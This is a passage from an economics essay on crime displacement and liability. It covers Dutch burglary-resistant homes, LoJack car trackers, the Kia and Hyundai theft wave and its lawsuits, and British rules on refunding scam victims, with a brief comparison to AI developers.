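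Vollaard and van Ours found no significant increase in bicycle theft or theft from cars around the new homes, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a complete shift from burglary to these lesser thefts. Their best estimates were increases of 0.33 and 0.28 percentage points a year, which could both be chance, while burglary fell by only about 0.28 points. The main result is also less certain when the comparison is limited to homes built shortly before and after the change. The estimates are roughly the same size, but there are so few burglaries that they are no longer statistically significant.

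The doors and windows added about €430 to the price of a home, and Vollaard and van Ours value the burglaries prevented over 75 years at €460. The costs would exceed the benefits if burglary became just 7% less common for other reasons, and burglary in the Netherlands was already declining during the survey.

Their figures also show why a buyer might reasonably refuse to pay. About a third of the cost of a burglary is police and court time, which taxpayers fund. That leaves the household and its insurer with about €310 of the €460, which is less than the €430 the protection costs. The rule makes home buyers spend money partly for the benefit of taxpayers.

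### Private precautions and their effect on others

Economists have a theory that whether people buy too much or too little protection depends largely on whether a thief can see it. Charles Clotfelter set out parts of the theory in the 1970s, and Steven Shavell in 1991 and Koo Hui-Wen and Ivan Png in 1994 developed it further.

If a thief can see that a car has a lock, he can choose the car beside it. The lock's owner counts the whole reduction in his risk as a gain, but some of that risk has moved to his neighbour, so people may buy more locks than are worth having. If the protection is hidden, the thief cannot tell which cars have it, so it deters theft from everyone. The buyer gets only a small part of that benefit and may not think it worth the money. Hotte and Van Ypersele reach the same result with a formal model in *Individual Protection Against Property Crime*. In their model, visible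 protection always harms other people, and hidden protection does nothing to deter theft from its owner in particular.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a visible lock and a hidden tracker each cost $60 a year:

| | Visible lock | Hidden tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the buyer | $100 | $40 |
| Effect on other owners | −$50 | +$300 |
| Cost | $60 | $60 |
| Net gain to the buyer | $40 | −$20 |
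| Net gain to everyone | −$10 | $280 |

People would buy the lock, which leaves the town as a whole worse off, but not the tracker, which would help the town a great deal.

The result for the lock depends on how much of the prevented theft moves to others, which the table puts at half. If b is the buyer's benefit, c the cost and d the share that moves, the buyer gains when b > c, but society as a whole gains only when b(1 − d) > c. With d at 0.18 instead of 0.5, the lock in the table would bring a net gain of $22. People therefore buy too many locks only when the cost lies between b(1 − d) and b, a range that is narrow if little theft moves. The reviews of displacement suggest that it is often small in ordinary crime. The formula leaves out savings to the police, which favour protection. It also assumes that people weigh the costs and benefits correctly, though the Dutch evidence suggests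 that many don't.

Real devices are often partly visible. A thief can't see an immobiliser from the street, but a Dutch number plate reveals roughly how old a car is, so he can guess whether it has one. Cars built just before immobilisers became standard had a lower theft rate than slightly older ones, perhaps because thieves mistook them for protected cars.

### A hidden tracker in American cities

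LoJack is a radio device about the size of a pack of cards, which installers hide in a different place in each car. When the owner reports the car stolen, the company switches the device on remotely and the police follow its signal. According to the company, 90% of the cars are recovered within a day. American cars with LoJack carried no sticker, so thieves could not tell which ones had it.

LoJack, a hidden car tracker, launched in Massachusetts in 1986, reached South Florida in 1988, and covered 12 markets by the end of 1994. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) used LoJack's arrival to measure how far one person's precaution protects others. A car with LoJack is no less likely to be stolen than a similar car nearby, so if theft falls across the city, almost all of the benefit goes to other people.

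Ayres and Levitt found that theft fell sharply in central cities and by less in the rest of the state. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary from the NBER, the economics research organisation that first circulated the study, reports that theft rates had fallen by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach since LoJack arrived. Ayres and Levitt calculated that in high-crime areas each additional device brought society benefits worth fifteen times its cost. The buyer received less than 10% of those benefits.

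The obvious doubt is whether so few devices could have had such a large effect. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, puts the proportion of cars with LoJack in the American study at only 1.5% to 2%. A teenager who steals one car faces a 2% chance that it has a tracker, which is unlikely to change his mind. But a workshop that breaks up stolen cars for parts takes in many of them, and a single tracker can lead the police to its door. If each car has a 2% chance of carrying one, the chance that at least one of 50 cars does is

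1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

so the effect is plausible where theft is a business, and much less so where it is mostly joyriding.

Some of the fall in individual cities may have had causes other than LoJack. Other kinds of crime changed little, which is evidence against a general improvement in policing, but a police campaign against car thieves or better locks on new cars could still have contributed. If LoJack went first to places where theft was unusually high, some of the decline might have happened anyway. Theft also fell outside the central cities, though by less, which suggests that thieves did not simply move there.

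### The same tracker in Mexico

In Mexico, the company that sold LoJack signed an exclusive agreement with Ford. Ford started in 2001 with one model in the state of Jalisco, and went on to fit the tracker free to particular new models in four states, which included the country's two largest metropolitan areas. Ford dealers advertised which models had it. The device was just as hard to find as in America, but a thief in Mexico could tell from the model whether a car was likely to have one.

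Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 and sales figures for each model in each state. He compared each group of cars with its own earlier trend rather than with cars in other states, because thieves might have moved to those states. Theft of the cars protected by LoJack fell by 48%, or about 119 cars a year. Theft of the same models in states without LoJack rose by about 22 cars a year, so 18% of the prevented thefts had moved there. He found no clear shift to other models, even in the states with LoJack, which suggests that many thieves were stealing particular models for their parts.

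These thefts moved across state borders, much further than most studies of displacement cover. But 82% of the prevented thefts did not reappear, at least among the cars he studied. Visible protection can harm other people, as the theory predicts, but here the harm was much smaller than the benefit. Car theft in Mexico can also harm more than property, since more than half of vehicle thefts there take place at gunpoint.

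The estimate of 18% is not very secure. Gonzalez-Navarro concluded in his 2008 draft that most of the prevented thefts moved to neighbouring states, but in the later version he put the share at less than a fifth. He also assumes that nothing else disturbed the trend in theft when LoJack arrived. The records show where a dealer sold a car, not where its owner lived, and they cover only insured cars, though the insurers concerned had more than 80% of the market.

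The two LoJack studies also don't cleanly test the effect of visibility, because Mexican and American thieves, police forces and markets for stolen parts differ in many other ways. However, according to the draft, all the protected Fords had a working tracker when new, but only about 40% still did after three years, because owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service. Theft of the older cars stayed just as low. Thieves were evidently avoiding the model, so owners who had stopped paying benefited from those who still paid.

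Ford charged the same price for a model throughout Mexico, but only buyers in four states got a LoJack tracker. Buyers in the other states then had more of their cars stolen.

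## Kia and Hyundai cars that a video taught people to steal

Like Ford in Mexico, Hyundai and Kia, two Korean carmakers in one group, gave some buyers less protection than others, but on a much larger scale. From 2011 to 2022 they sold 25 models in the United States without an immobiliser or an equivalent, according to *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025), a Ninth Circuit appeals court order in a lawsuit by 17 American cities and towns. *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* (Santiago, 2026) reports that the same models had immobilisers as standard in Canada.

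For most of a decade, the lack of immobilisers in many Hyundai and Kia cars hardly mattered. *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (Huang, 2025) uses records from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a non-profit that collects American insurers' claims. Only 26% of the two makes' 2015 model lines had an immobiliser as standard, compared with 96% of other manufacturers' lines. Yet before 2020 their owners claimed for theft about as often as everyone else. In late 2020, a group of teenagers began posting videos showing how to steal the cars with simple tools, often in under a minute. The cars were no easier to steal than before, but few people had known how, and the videos removed that barrier to misuse without any help from AI.

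Thefts rose sharply in the first half of 2021 and kept rising for two years. Among the cars the companies later listed for a software fix, theft claims peaked in mid-2023 at about 37 a year per 1,000 insured cars, compared with an average below three for all makes of the same age. Auto Dealer Today reports that losses from Hyundai and Kia thefts reached more than 30 times their 2019 level after the craze drew attention in Wisconsin in 2021.

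Thefts of Kias and Hyundais in Los Angeles rose by about 85% in 2022, and their share of all stolen cars went from 13% to 20%, according to Used Car News' *AG Coalition Settles with Kia, Hyundai*. These figures imply that thefts of other makes also rose, by roughly a tenth. The videos probably brought in new thieves, because thefts of other makes should have fallen if existing thieves had switched to Kias and Hyundais.

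### Who paid for the thefts

Many owners had their cars stolen, and the rest found that their cars were worth less. Some insurers stopped renewing policies on the affected models, and Actuarial Review reports that this was still happening in 2024. New York's regulator put several of the models on a list of vehicles that are difficult to insure. Where a policy covered theft, the insurer bore most of the loss. If it then raised premiums for all its customers, people with other makes of car helped to pay. Owners without theft cover bore the whole loss, and their thefts do not appear in HLDI's figures.

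Other victims had never dealt with either company. The cities allege that police officers were shot, stabbed or otherwise injured while responding to the thefts, and that thieves sped through school zones and crowds in stolen cars. Courthouse News reports that in 2023, teenagers fleeing police in a stolen Kia in Hilliard, Ohio, crashed and killed Matthew Moshi, 36. Moshi could not have prevented this by buying a lock or insurance for his own car.

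### Wheel locks, software and a metal sleeve

Hyundai's first offer was a security kit that owners could buy from October 2022. The carmakers also recommended steering-wheel locks and gave some to cities to hand out for free. City staff spent time distributing them, and drivers had to fit one every time they parked.

In February 2023 the companies began offering a free software update that prevents the engine from starting without the key. According to Automotive Dive, almost 4 million Hyundais and 4.5 million Kias were eligible. Other affected cars could not receive the update. Owners had to arrange the installation, and the protection worked only if they locked the doors with the key fob each time they left the car. Updated cars also got a window sticker to deter thieves.

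Huang compared theft claims in 2023 and 2024 for eligible cars with and without the update, adjusting for factors including model, state, population density and the driver's age. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole car. But they had 50% more vandalism claims, probably because thieves damaged them before discovering that the cars would not start. Many thieves evidently did not notice the sticker or did not believe it, so the update, like the burglar-resistant doors in the Netherlands, stopped many thefts but not the attempts.

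Owners chose whether to get the update, which weakens the comparison. Careful owners may have got it sooner and also parked in safer places, in which case the comparison overstates the update's effect. But owners who had already suffered a theft attempt may have been especially keen to get it, which would make the update look less effective than it was.

By December 2024, 41% of the eligible Hyundais and 40% of the eligible Kias in HLDI's database had received the software upgrade. The carmakers' own figure was about 60% by July 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Software Upgrades for Hyundai, Kia Help Cut Theft Rates, HLDI Research Finds* (2024). HLDI's count may include scrapped cars, which would explain part of the gap. Even by the carmakers' figure, about two in five owners had not taken up the free repair, although the danger was well publicised.

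Theft claims for all the eligible cars together, updated or not, nevertheless fell by about 70% between mid-2023 and December 2024. The update's direct effect can explain only part of this. If it reached 40% of the cars and cut their risk by 46%, it would have reduced total theft by

0.40 × 0.46 ≈ 18%

and with 60% of cars updated, by 28%. Claims also fell for cars without the update, especially in late 2024. Huang suggests that thieves who had heard about the update began to avoid both makes, which would be a diffusion of benefits to owners who had done nothing. The craze may also have been passing anyway, and these data cannot separate the two explanations.

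State governments thought the update inadequate. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* records the states' allegation that thieves could and did easily bypass it. The allegation is compatible with Huang's results, because a measure that halves thefts on average can still fail often. Fortune (2025) reports that one man at the Minnesota attorney general's news conference had had his car stolen nine times, seven of them after a software fix.

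In December 2025 the companies settled with the attorneys general of 35 states and agreed to offer a free zinc sleeve that strengthens the ignition lock, including for cars that had previously qualified only for the software. The offer covers about 7 million cars, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Owners have a year from the companies' notice to get the sleeve fitted at a dealer, so this protection again depends on owners bringing in their cars. The companies also agreed to pay up to $9 million to consumers and the states, and to fit immobilisers to all future cars sold in the United States. The last promise probably cost them little, because both had already made immobilisers standard by the 2022 model year.

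### Whether thieves turned to other makes

The National Insurance Crime Bureau, an American non-profit organisation, tracks thefts of all makes. Its figures, in The Truth About Cars' *Car Thefts Dropped 23 Percent with Hyundai Elantra Most Stolen*, show that Hyundais and Kias made up 21% of stolen vehicles in 2023, 16% in 2024 and 14% in 2025. Total thefts fell by 23% in 2025. Other makes therefore accounted for 84% of thefts in 2024 and 86% of a smaller total in 2025, so the number of thefts of other makes changed by a factor of

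0.86 × 0.77 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.79

which is a fall of about 21%. Thefts of Hyundais and Kias fell by about a third.

There is no sign that thieves moved to other makes in large numbers. A fall in car theft for other reasons could have hidden some switching, and without a control group nobody can tell how far thefts of other makes would have fallen without it. But most other cars had immobilisers, so teenagers who knew only the trick from the videos could not easily steal them. Thieves who stole for profit had more reason to learn another method.

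### The dispute over blame

Many of the thieves were teenagers who could not have paid for the damage. Owners, insurers, cities and crash victims sued the carmakers instead.

The owners' case ended in a $145 million settlement. Clough (2026), in *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*, reports that an appeals court upheld it in January 2026, despite two objectors who thought it gave too little to people whose cars had never been stolen. The settlement comes to about $17 for each of the roughly 8.5 million cars in the update campaign, which would not cover much of a fall in resale value.

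About 200 insurers want Kia and Hyundai to repay what they spent on theft claims. In November 2023 James Selna, the federal trial judge in California, let them sue after considering the objection that insurers collect premiums to bear such losses. He said that on the insurers' account the fault lay "almost entirely on the defendants" (Carrier Management, 2023). The Korean parent companies later won dismissal on the ground that American courts had no authority over them. The appeals court reversed that dismissal in September 2026 but left one part of the question to the trial court. *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup* (Leong, 2026) puts the revived claims at about $1 billion.

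The companies' main defence is that their cars met federal standard 114, which requires a minimum of theft protection but not an immobiliser. The Ninth Circuit let cities in Wisconsin and Ohio sue for negligence, but Judge Bridget Bade dissented. She argued that regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose a device so that they could develop better ones, and that state courts could not take this freedom away by penalising those who chose something other than an immobiliser. The cities reply that they would have accepted any equivalent device. Selna noted the insurers' allegation that the cars lacked the kind of anti-theft device the standard requires, which would defeat the companies' defence if true.

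In the crash victims' case, the federal standard counted against the companies. A trial court in Ohio had dismissed claims by Moshi's widow and by Donald Strench, a driver who was permanently injured in another crash. Ohio courts generally do not hold a car's owner liable for what a thief does with it, and the trial court treated the manufacturers the same way. In September 2025 the Sixth Circuit reversed the dismissal by two votes to one in *Moshi v. Kia America, Inc* (2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Confront Claims in Car Theft Casualty Lawsuits* (2025), the court reasoned that data linking car theft to accidents had prompted the standard, so a jury could decide that the companies should have known of the danger.

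Kia and Hyundai also blamed social media. CBT News reports that in 2022 they called themselves victims of a "coordinated effort" by its users. The videos clearly set off the thefts, and a platform that removed them early might have limited the spread. But a platform could not make the cars harder to steal, and removing a video does little once thousands of people have learned the method. The owners had even less control. Few buyers would have asked a dealer about immobilisers, and owners who later ignored the update were neglecting a problem that someone else had created.

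The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged New York's highest court not to impose a duty to protect people from criminals merely because the harm was foreseeable. Its concern about where such liability would end is reasonable, since manufacturers can foresee that criminals will misuse all sorts of products. Selna had answered that the case before him concerned one particular decision, to leave out a device, and that such decisions "will determine the burden others will bear to respond to such theft". The New York court never ruled, because the parties settled in April 2026. The other rulings only allow the cases to continue, and the judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

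### The cost of adding protection later

According to the Minnesota Attorney General (2025), the carmakers estimate that the zinc sleeves could cost more than $500 million, or roughly $70 a car. The Dutch study of immobilisers found that they cost about €50 a car. At that price, fitting them to the same 7 million cars from the start would have cost about €350 million. Hyundai and Kia may have faced a different cost, but Selna called the burden of fitting reasonable protection "relatively slight".

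The later repair is not enormously more expensive per car than a factory immobiliser, and the two differ more in the protection they give. An immobiliser protects every car from the first day and requires nothing of the owner, whereas the sleeve came after about five years of thefts and protects only the cars whose owners book an appointment. The companies must also pay for the software campaign and the settlements, and perhaps for the insurers' losses. None of these payments compensates a city for police time unless the city wins or settles its own case.

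The carmakers could have prevented the thefts at a lower cost than anyone else, but for years they had little reason to do so. Leaving out engine immobilizers saved money for them, or for their customers through lower prices, while other people bore most of the cost of a theft. Lawsuits have since shifted some of that cost to the carmakers.

### Supplying the target and supplying the tool

Kia saved money on safety and left others to deal with the crime, but it supplied the target of that crime, whereas an AI developer usually supplies a tool. When criminals use AI to break into a hospital's computers, the closest counterpart to Kia is the company that sold the hospital flawed software. The AI developer is more like the people who made the videos, except that it can monitor how people use the models it hosts.

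The difference affects how much a precaution inconveniences honest people and how well it works. An immobiliser barely affects an honest driver, whereas a model's refusals also get in the way of honest users. A thief who wants a Kia has to get past Kia's security, but a fraudster can try another model if one refuses. The police can also see who made a stolen car, while the victim of a fraudulent email rarely knows which model was used to write it.

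A similar distinction has come up in American lawsuits over guns. In 2001 New York's highest court held that gun makers did not owe the relatives of people killed with handguns a duty of care in how they marketed and distributed guns, partly because the connection between maker and victim was too remote. The court remarked that the guns were not defective and that, if anything, "they work too well". The Ninth Circuit contrasted this with the cities' complaint that the cars did not work well enough. A language model that writes a persuasive fraudulent letter is closer to the gun in this respect, because honest customers pay for the same ability to write persuasively.

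That does not automatically excuse the supplier of a tool. In 2002 Ohio's Supreme Court let Cincinnati sue gun makers for negligence in designing and distributing their products. Congress protected gun makers from most such lawsuits in 2005, but the Ohio decision remains a precedent in other cases, and the Ninth Circuit relied on it in letting Ohio's cities sue Hyundai and Kia.

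## Bank fraud and the rules on refunding customers

Kia and Hyundai had little reason to fit immobilisers while other people bore most of the cost of theft. Similarly, weak security costs a bank money only if the bank has to refund customers when criminals take money from their accounts. Customers can do very little about the bank's security themselves. Countries have set different rules on who bears the loss, first for cash machines, then for cards, and now for scams in which customers send the money themselves.

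### Disputed cash-machine withdrawals

In 1980 a Citibank customer in New York told a court she had not made withdrawals the bank had charged to her account. The bank's expert testified that she must have made them, but the court believed her. The US Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed electronic transactions unless they could prove the customer had committed fraud. Many banks put cameras in their cash machines, which let them see who had taken the money.

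British courts demanded less of banks. The banks insisted that their systems could not be at fault, and told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had used the card. In 1994 a court convicted a policeman, John Munden, of attempted fraud after he disputed some withdrawals. He won his appeal two years later.

*Why Cryptosystems Fail*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, surveyed how retail banking systems had failed in practice. Most frauds came from setup errors and bad management, and few from technical attacks such as code-breaking. Only the banks could correct such errors, but British banks had little reason to look for them. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* argued that many security systems serve to shed liability as much as to reduce risk. A bank with impressive encryption could tell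 a court that the customer must be to blame, even if its own staff were careless with customers' PINs.

In a 2001 essay, *Why Information Security Is Hard*, he added that American banks had suffered much less fraud than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The American banks had also spent less on security, but more effectively. He was comparing a few countries that differed in other ways, and he had advised British customers in their lawsuits, so this is weak evidence on the size of the effect. The mechanism is still convincing, because a bank can see all the withdrawals from its machines and change how they work, while a customer sees only one statement.

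### Chip cards and where the fraud went

A magnetic stripe gives the same data for every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, and a PIN stops a thief from using a stolen card in a shop. British banks issued chip-and-PIN cards from about 2004. From January 2005, a shop that could not read the chip bore the loss from any fraud the chip would have stopped, which gave shops a reason to buy new terminals.

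According to APACS, the trade body that then collected the figures, losses in British shops fell by more than half between 2004 and 2008. Over the same period, losses on British cards used abroad rose from about £93 million to £230 million. Much of that increase was clearly fraud that had moved from Britain, because British cards still had a magnetic stripe and criminals could use copies in countries whose shops and cash machines did not check the chip.

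Fraud on purchases made online, by phone or by post also rose, from about £151 million to £328 million. An online shop can't read a chip, so some criminals probably switched to this kind of fraud. But APACS also reported that it grew about four and a half times between 2000 and 2008, while the value of online shopping grew nearly twelve times. Most of the long-run increase could have come from the growth of online shopping rather than from criminals changing methods.

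UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade association for British banks, gives losses for later years (in £ million):

| Year | Counterfeit cards | Purchases without the card | All card fraud | Of which abroad | Scams with transfers by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 36.9 | 432.3 | 618.1 | 200.1 | – |
| 2017 | 24.2 | 408.4 | 565.4 | 158.0 | – |
| 2018 | 16.3 | 506.4 | 671.4 | 174.8 | – |
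| 2019 | 12.8 | 470.2 | 620.6 | 170.7 | – |
| 2020 | 8.7 | 452.6 | 574.2 | 159.7 | 420.7 |
| 2021 | 4.7 | 412.5 | 524.5 | 140.5 | 583.2 |
| 2022 | 4.7 | 395.7 | 556.3 | 140.1 | 485.2 |
| 2023 | 4.7 | 360.5 | 551.3 | 134.5 | 459.7 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 412.5 | 592.5 | 163.1 | 484.0 |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 423.5 | 594.9 | 149.8 | 576.4 |

Card counterfeiting has almost disappeared, which UK Finance attributes to chips in British cards and their gradual adoption elsewhere. Losses from online shopping were slightly lower in 2025 than in 2016, so the fraud did not simply move there. People now spend far more by card, so total card fraud fell from about 8p to less than 6p per £100 spent.

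Cases of fraud without the card, however, more than doubled, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, while the average loss fell from £300 to £132. Banks now ask many online shoppers for a one-time passcode, and criminals have learned to talk customers into revealing it. This shift to another method earns criminals less per victim, but many more people have to cancel their cards.

American card networks made a similar change in October 2015. Until then, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit of it in a shop, so shops had no reason to pay for chip readers. Afterwards, the loss fell on whichever side, shop or bank, had not adopted the chip. The Federal Reserve found that fraud on in-person card payments fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote card payments rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. American online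 retail sales grew by roughly 15% that year. If remote fraud had grown at the same rate, it would have risen by about $0.5 billion, not $1.2 billion. The remaining $0.7 billion is nearly as large as the $0.8 billion fall in in-person fraud, so displacement to remote payments may have cancelled most of the gain in the first year. But these figures cover only one year, and large thefts of card data could also have caused the extra remote fraud.

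### Scams in which customers send the money

The last column of the table shows what banks call authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. Because the customer logs in, passes every security check and approves the payment, British banks for decades treated the loss as the customer's own. American law requires banks to refund transfers the customer did not authorise, but it still usually doesn't require them to refund transfers the customer was tricked into making.

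UK Finance divides these scams into eight types (losses again in £ million):

| What the criminal does | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poses as the police or the customer's bank | 90.9 | 137.3 | 78.9 | 55.5 |
| Poses as another organisation | 55.8 | 77.5 | 57.3 | 36.9 |
| Sends a false invoice or new account details | 68.8 | 56.7 | 50.3 | 41.3 |
| Poses as the victim's boss | 4.8 | 12.7 | 11.6 | 5.6 |
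| Sells goods that never arrive | 51.1 | 64.1 | 85.9 | 118.1 |
| Offers a fake investment | 109.4 | 171.7 | 107.8 | 221.5 |
| Pretends to be in a relationship | 17.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 | 39.2 |
| Asks for a fee to release money or goods | 22.2 | 32.1 | 31.3 | 58.4 |

In the first four types, the victim means to pay someone genuine, but the money goes elsewhere. These losses fell from £220 million to £139 million between 2020 and 2025. In the other four, the victim pays the intended person, who turns out to be a fraudster, and losses rose from £201 million to £437 million.

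Some criminals have probably moved from the first group to the second, because banks can check whether an account belongs to the person the customer means to pay, but can't easily tell whether an investment is real. The first group fell by only £81 million, about a third of the second group's increase, so this shift could explain more than a third of that increase only if the first group would otherwise have grown. Much of the rest of the increase may come from the growth of buying and investing online, since fake investments and sales often start with an advertisement or a message on social media.

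### Britain's refund rule

From 2019 many large British banks followed a voluntary code on refunds. In 2023 firms following the code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to scams, while other firms refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. The regulator made refunds compulsory from October 2024.

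The victim's bank must normally refund them within five business days, and the bank that received the money must then pay half of the refund. The victim's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, so a customer who loses £10,000 gets back at least £9,900. The compulsory refund is capped at £85,000 per claim, which covers more than 99% of eligible claims. Only individuals, charities and very small businesses qualify.

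Customers must take account of the bank's warnings, report the scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a report to the police. A bank can refuse a refund to a customer who fails to do this, but City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* explains that the customer must have been "grossly negligent", which means more than ordinary carelessness. A bank can't refuse a refund on these grounds, or charge the excess, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.

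The rule does not cover payments to foreign accounts or cryptocurrency exchanges, and it usually does not cover transfers between a person's own accounts. Customers have 13 months to claim, which may be too short for some investment scams.

Making the receiving bank pay half was the larger change. Criminals collect the money in "mule" accounts, which they open under false names or borrow from other people. The bank holding such an account is well placed to notice large sums arriving from strangers and leaving at once. Before 2024, it generally lost nothing from the fraud.

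### Refunds, losses and the banks' response

Frontier Economics found that banks refunded 65% of all scam losses after the rule, including losses it didn't cover, compared with 54% before. For claims the rule did cover, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* gives a refund rate of 97%. Refund rates still varied between banks, from 21% of losses at one firm to 94% at another, although differences in record-keeping explain part of this range.

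Monthly scam losses through Faster Payments, the system that carries most British transfers, also fell. After adjustment for the usual summer peak, they were about 21% lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116.

Every bank came under the rule at once, so there was no control group. Frontier Economics compared how much different banks improved. The five that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%. The rule could explain this difference, since the first group had the most to lose from paying half of refunds. But banks with unusually high fraud in one period will often have less in the next, whatever the rules, and several banks in the first group had weak controls that they might have improved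 anyway.

Interviews support the theory more directly. One firm that had seldom refunded customers before the rule called it "the main driver behind the investment" in new software, payment holds and warnings. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Banks that had followed the voluntary code reported smaller changes, mostly in checks on incoming money, where the rule gave them a new reason to act.

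UK Finance's totals seem to contradict the evaluation, because they show losses rising by 19% in 2025. The results differ partly because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, while the evaluation counts it when the money leaves the account. An investment scam that started in 2023 can therefore appear in UK Finance's figures for 2025. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluation included only scams that victims reported within six months. UK Finance objects that this leaves out many romance and investment scams, which victims take longest to recognise.

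The objection is fair, since fake investments cause more loss than any other type of scam. Even without them, UK Finance's figure for total losses was £355 million in 2025, about the same as the £352 million in 2023. That figure includes business accounts and foreign payments, which the rule mostly excludes, so losses from the scams the rule covers may have fallen. Still, the figure suggests that British customers as a whole were not losing much less.

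Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses from scam transfers have since risen, reaching £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, and that cases rose by 25%. The evaluation had already found an increase in scam payments in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly for small amounts. The rule may have caused a one-off fall in scams, which then began to grow again from a lower level.

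Banks paid about the same total in refunds as before, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. But they spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims and paperwork. Customers gained about £73 million a year, £39 million of it from the larger share refunded and £34 million from losses they no longer suffered. (The £73 million matches the fall in fraud only by coincidence.) Banks may pass some of this extra cost on to all their customers.

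### Whether refunds make customers careless

If customers know they will get their money back, they may take less care, or invent a scam to claim a refund. Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers took less care and little evidence that they invented scams. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution and 0.5% because they believed the customer was lying.

These percentages measure what banks can prove, and some banks told the evaluators that the exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground, while others never used it.

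A better reason to doubt that refunds have made people careless is that most people don't know about them. In a survey in January 2025, only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule, and only half of scam victims asked for their money back. But this also means that the rule's effect on carelessness hasn't been properly tested. If more people learn about the rule, they may become less careful, most likely with small online purchases, where losses are modest and customers are looking for a bargain. Customers got back 78% of the money they lost to fake sellers in 2025, compared with 29% in 2020.

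Even with refunds, customers have reasons to be careful. A victim still has to make a claim, may lose £100, and has to live with having been deceived. In the regulator's survey, 85% of victims reported long-term effects.

### Movement to foreign payments and cryptocurrency

A refund rule that covers only some payments encourages banks to guard those payments first and criminals to use the others. Losses on payments from personal accounts to foreign accounts were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose from about £21 million to £60 million by 2025. Most of the people interviewed for the evaluation thought criminals were moving to payments the rule doesn't cover.

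If the rule caused the whole increase of £39 million, then about £53 moved abroad for every £100 of domestic fraud it prevented. That share is much larger than in most studies of street crime, and much larger than the 18% of car thefts that moved between Mexican states. It is an upper limit, because foreign scams might have grown anyway and the rule may have prevented more than £73 million of fraud. Frontier Economics estimates a further £18 million from scams that victims had not yet reported, which would lower the share to 43%.

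Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose even more, from roughly £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. They had been rising since spring 2023, well before the rule, so the growth of cryptocurrency explains at least some of the increase. The evaluation's measure of domestic scams already includes many of these payments, and it still fell.

Whether the rule was worth its cost depends on this possible displacement. If we leave it out, the benefit exceeds the banks' extra spending by £17 million to £29 million a year. If we count the unreported scams and the entire rise in foreign ones, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still expects a net gain because scams would probably have increased without the rule, which is plausible but hasn't been measured.

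### Whether platforms and phone companies pay

British banks complain that they alone have to refund victims, although most scams begin elsewhere. UK Finance reports that 66% of cases in 2025 began online, accounting for 32% of losses, and 17% began with a call or text, accounting for 28%. These figures rely on what victims told their banks, and the origin of the scams behind a quarter of the losses is unknown. UK Finance also represents the firms that would save money if others paid. But when it shared information with one large platform in a trial, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements, which suggests that platforms can do more than they have done.

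Other governments have spread the responsibility more widely, though usually with weaker rights for victims:

| | When a victim gets money back | Online platforms | Phone companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | In most domestic scams, even if the banks took care | Pay nothing towards refunds | Pay nothing towards refunds |
| EU rules agreed in November 2025 | When the criminal posed as the customer's bank, or a bank neglected required checks | Repay the bank if they knew of fraudulent content and did not remove it | Must help to prevent fraud, but do not share the refund |
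| Singapore, from December 2024 | In some phishing cases, if a bank or phone company neglected its duties | Not covered | Pay if the bank did its duty and they did not |
| Australia, law passed in February 2025 | If a regulated firm neglected its duties | Can have to pay | Can have to pay |

Singapore's rules apply when a customer enters account details on a fake website and a criminal uses them to take money. They exclude scams in which customers make the transfer themselves. The rules assign the loss in a fixed order. A bank that neglected a listed duty, such as sending an alert for each payment, bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block a fraudulent text, the phone company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss.

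Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires firms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams. The government chose to apply it first to banks, phone companies and some digital platforms. A court can fine a firm more than A$50 million for a serious breach, and victims can seek compensation from any firm that failed in its duties. But victims have no automatic right to a refund, and may find it hard to show what a platform or phone company did wrong.

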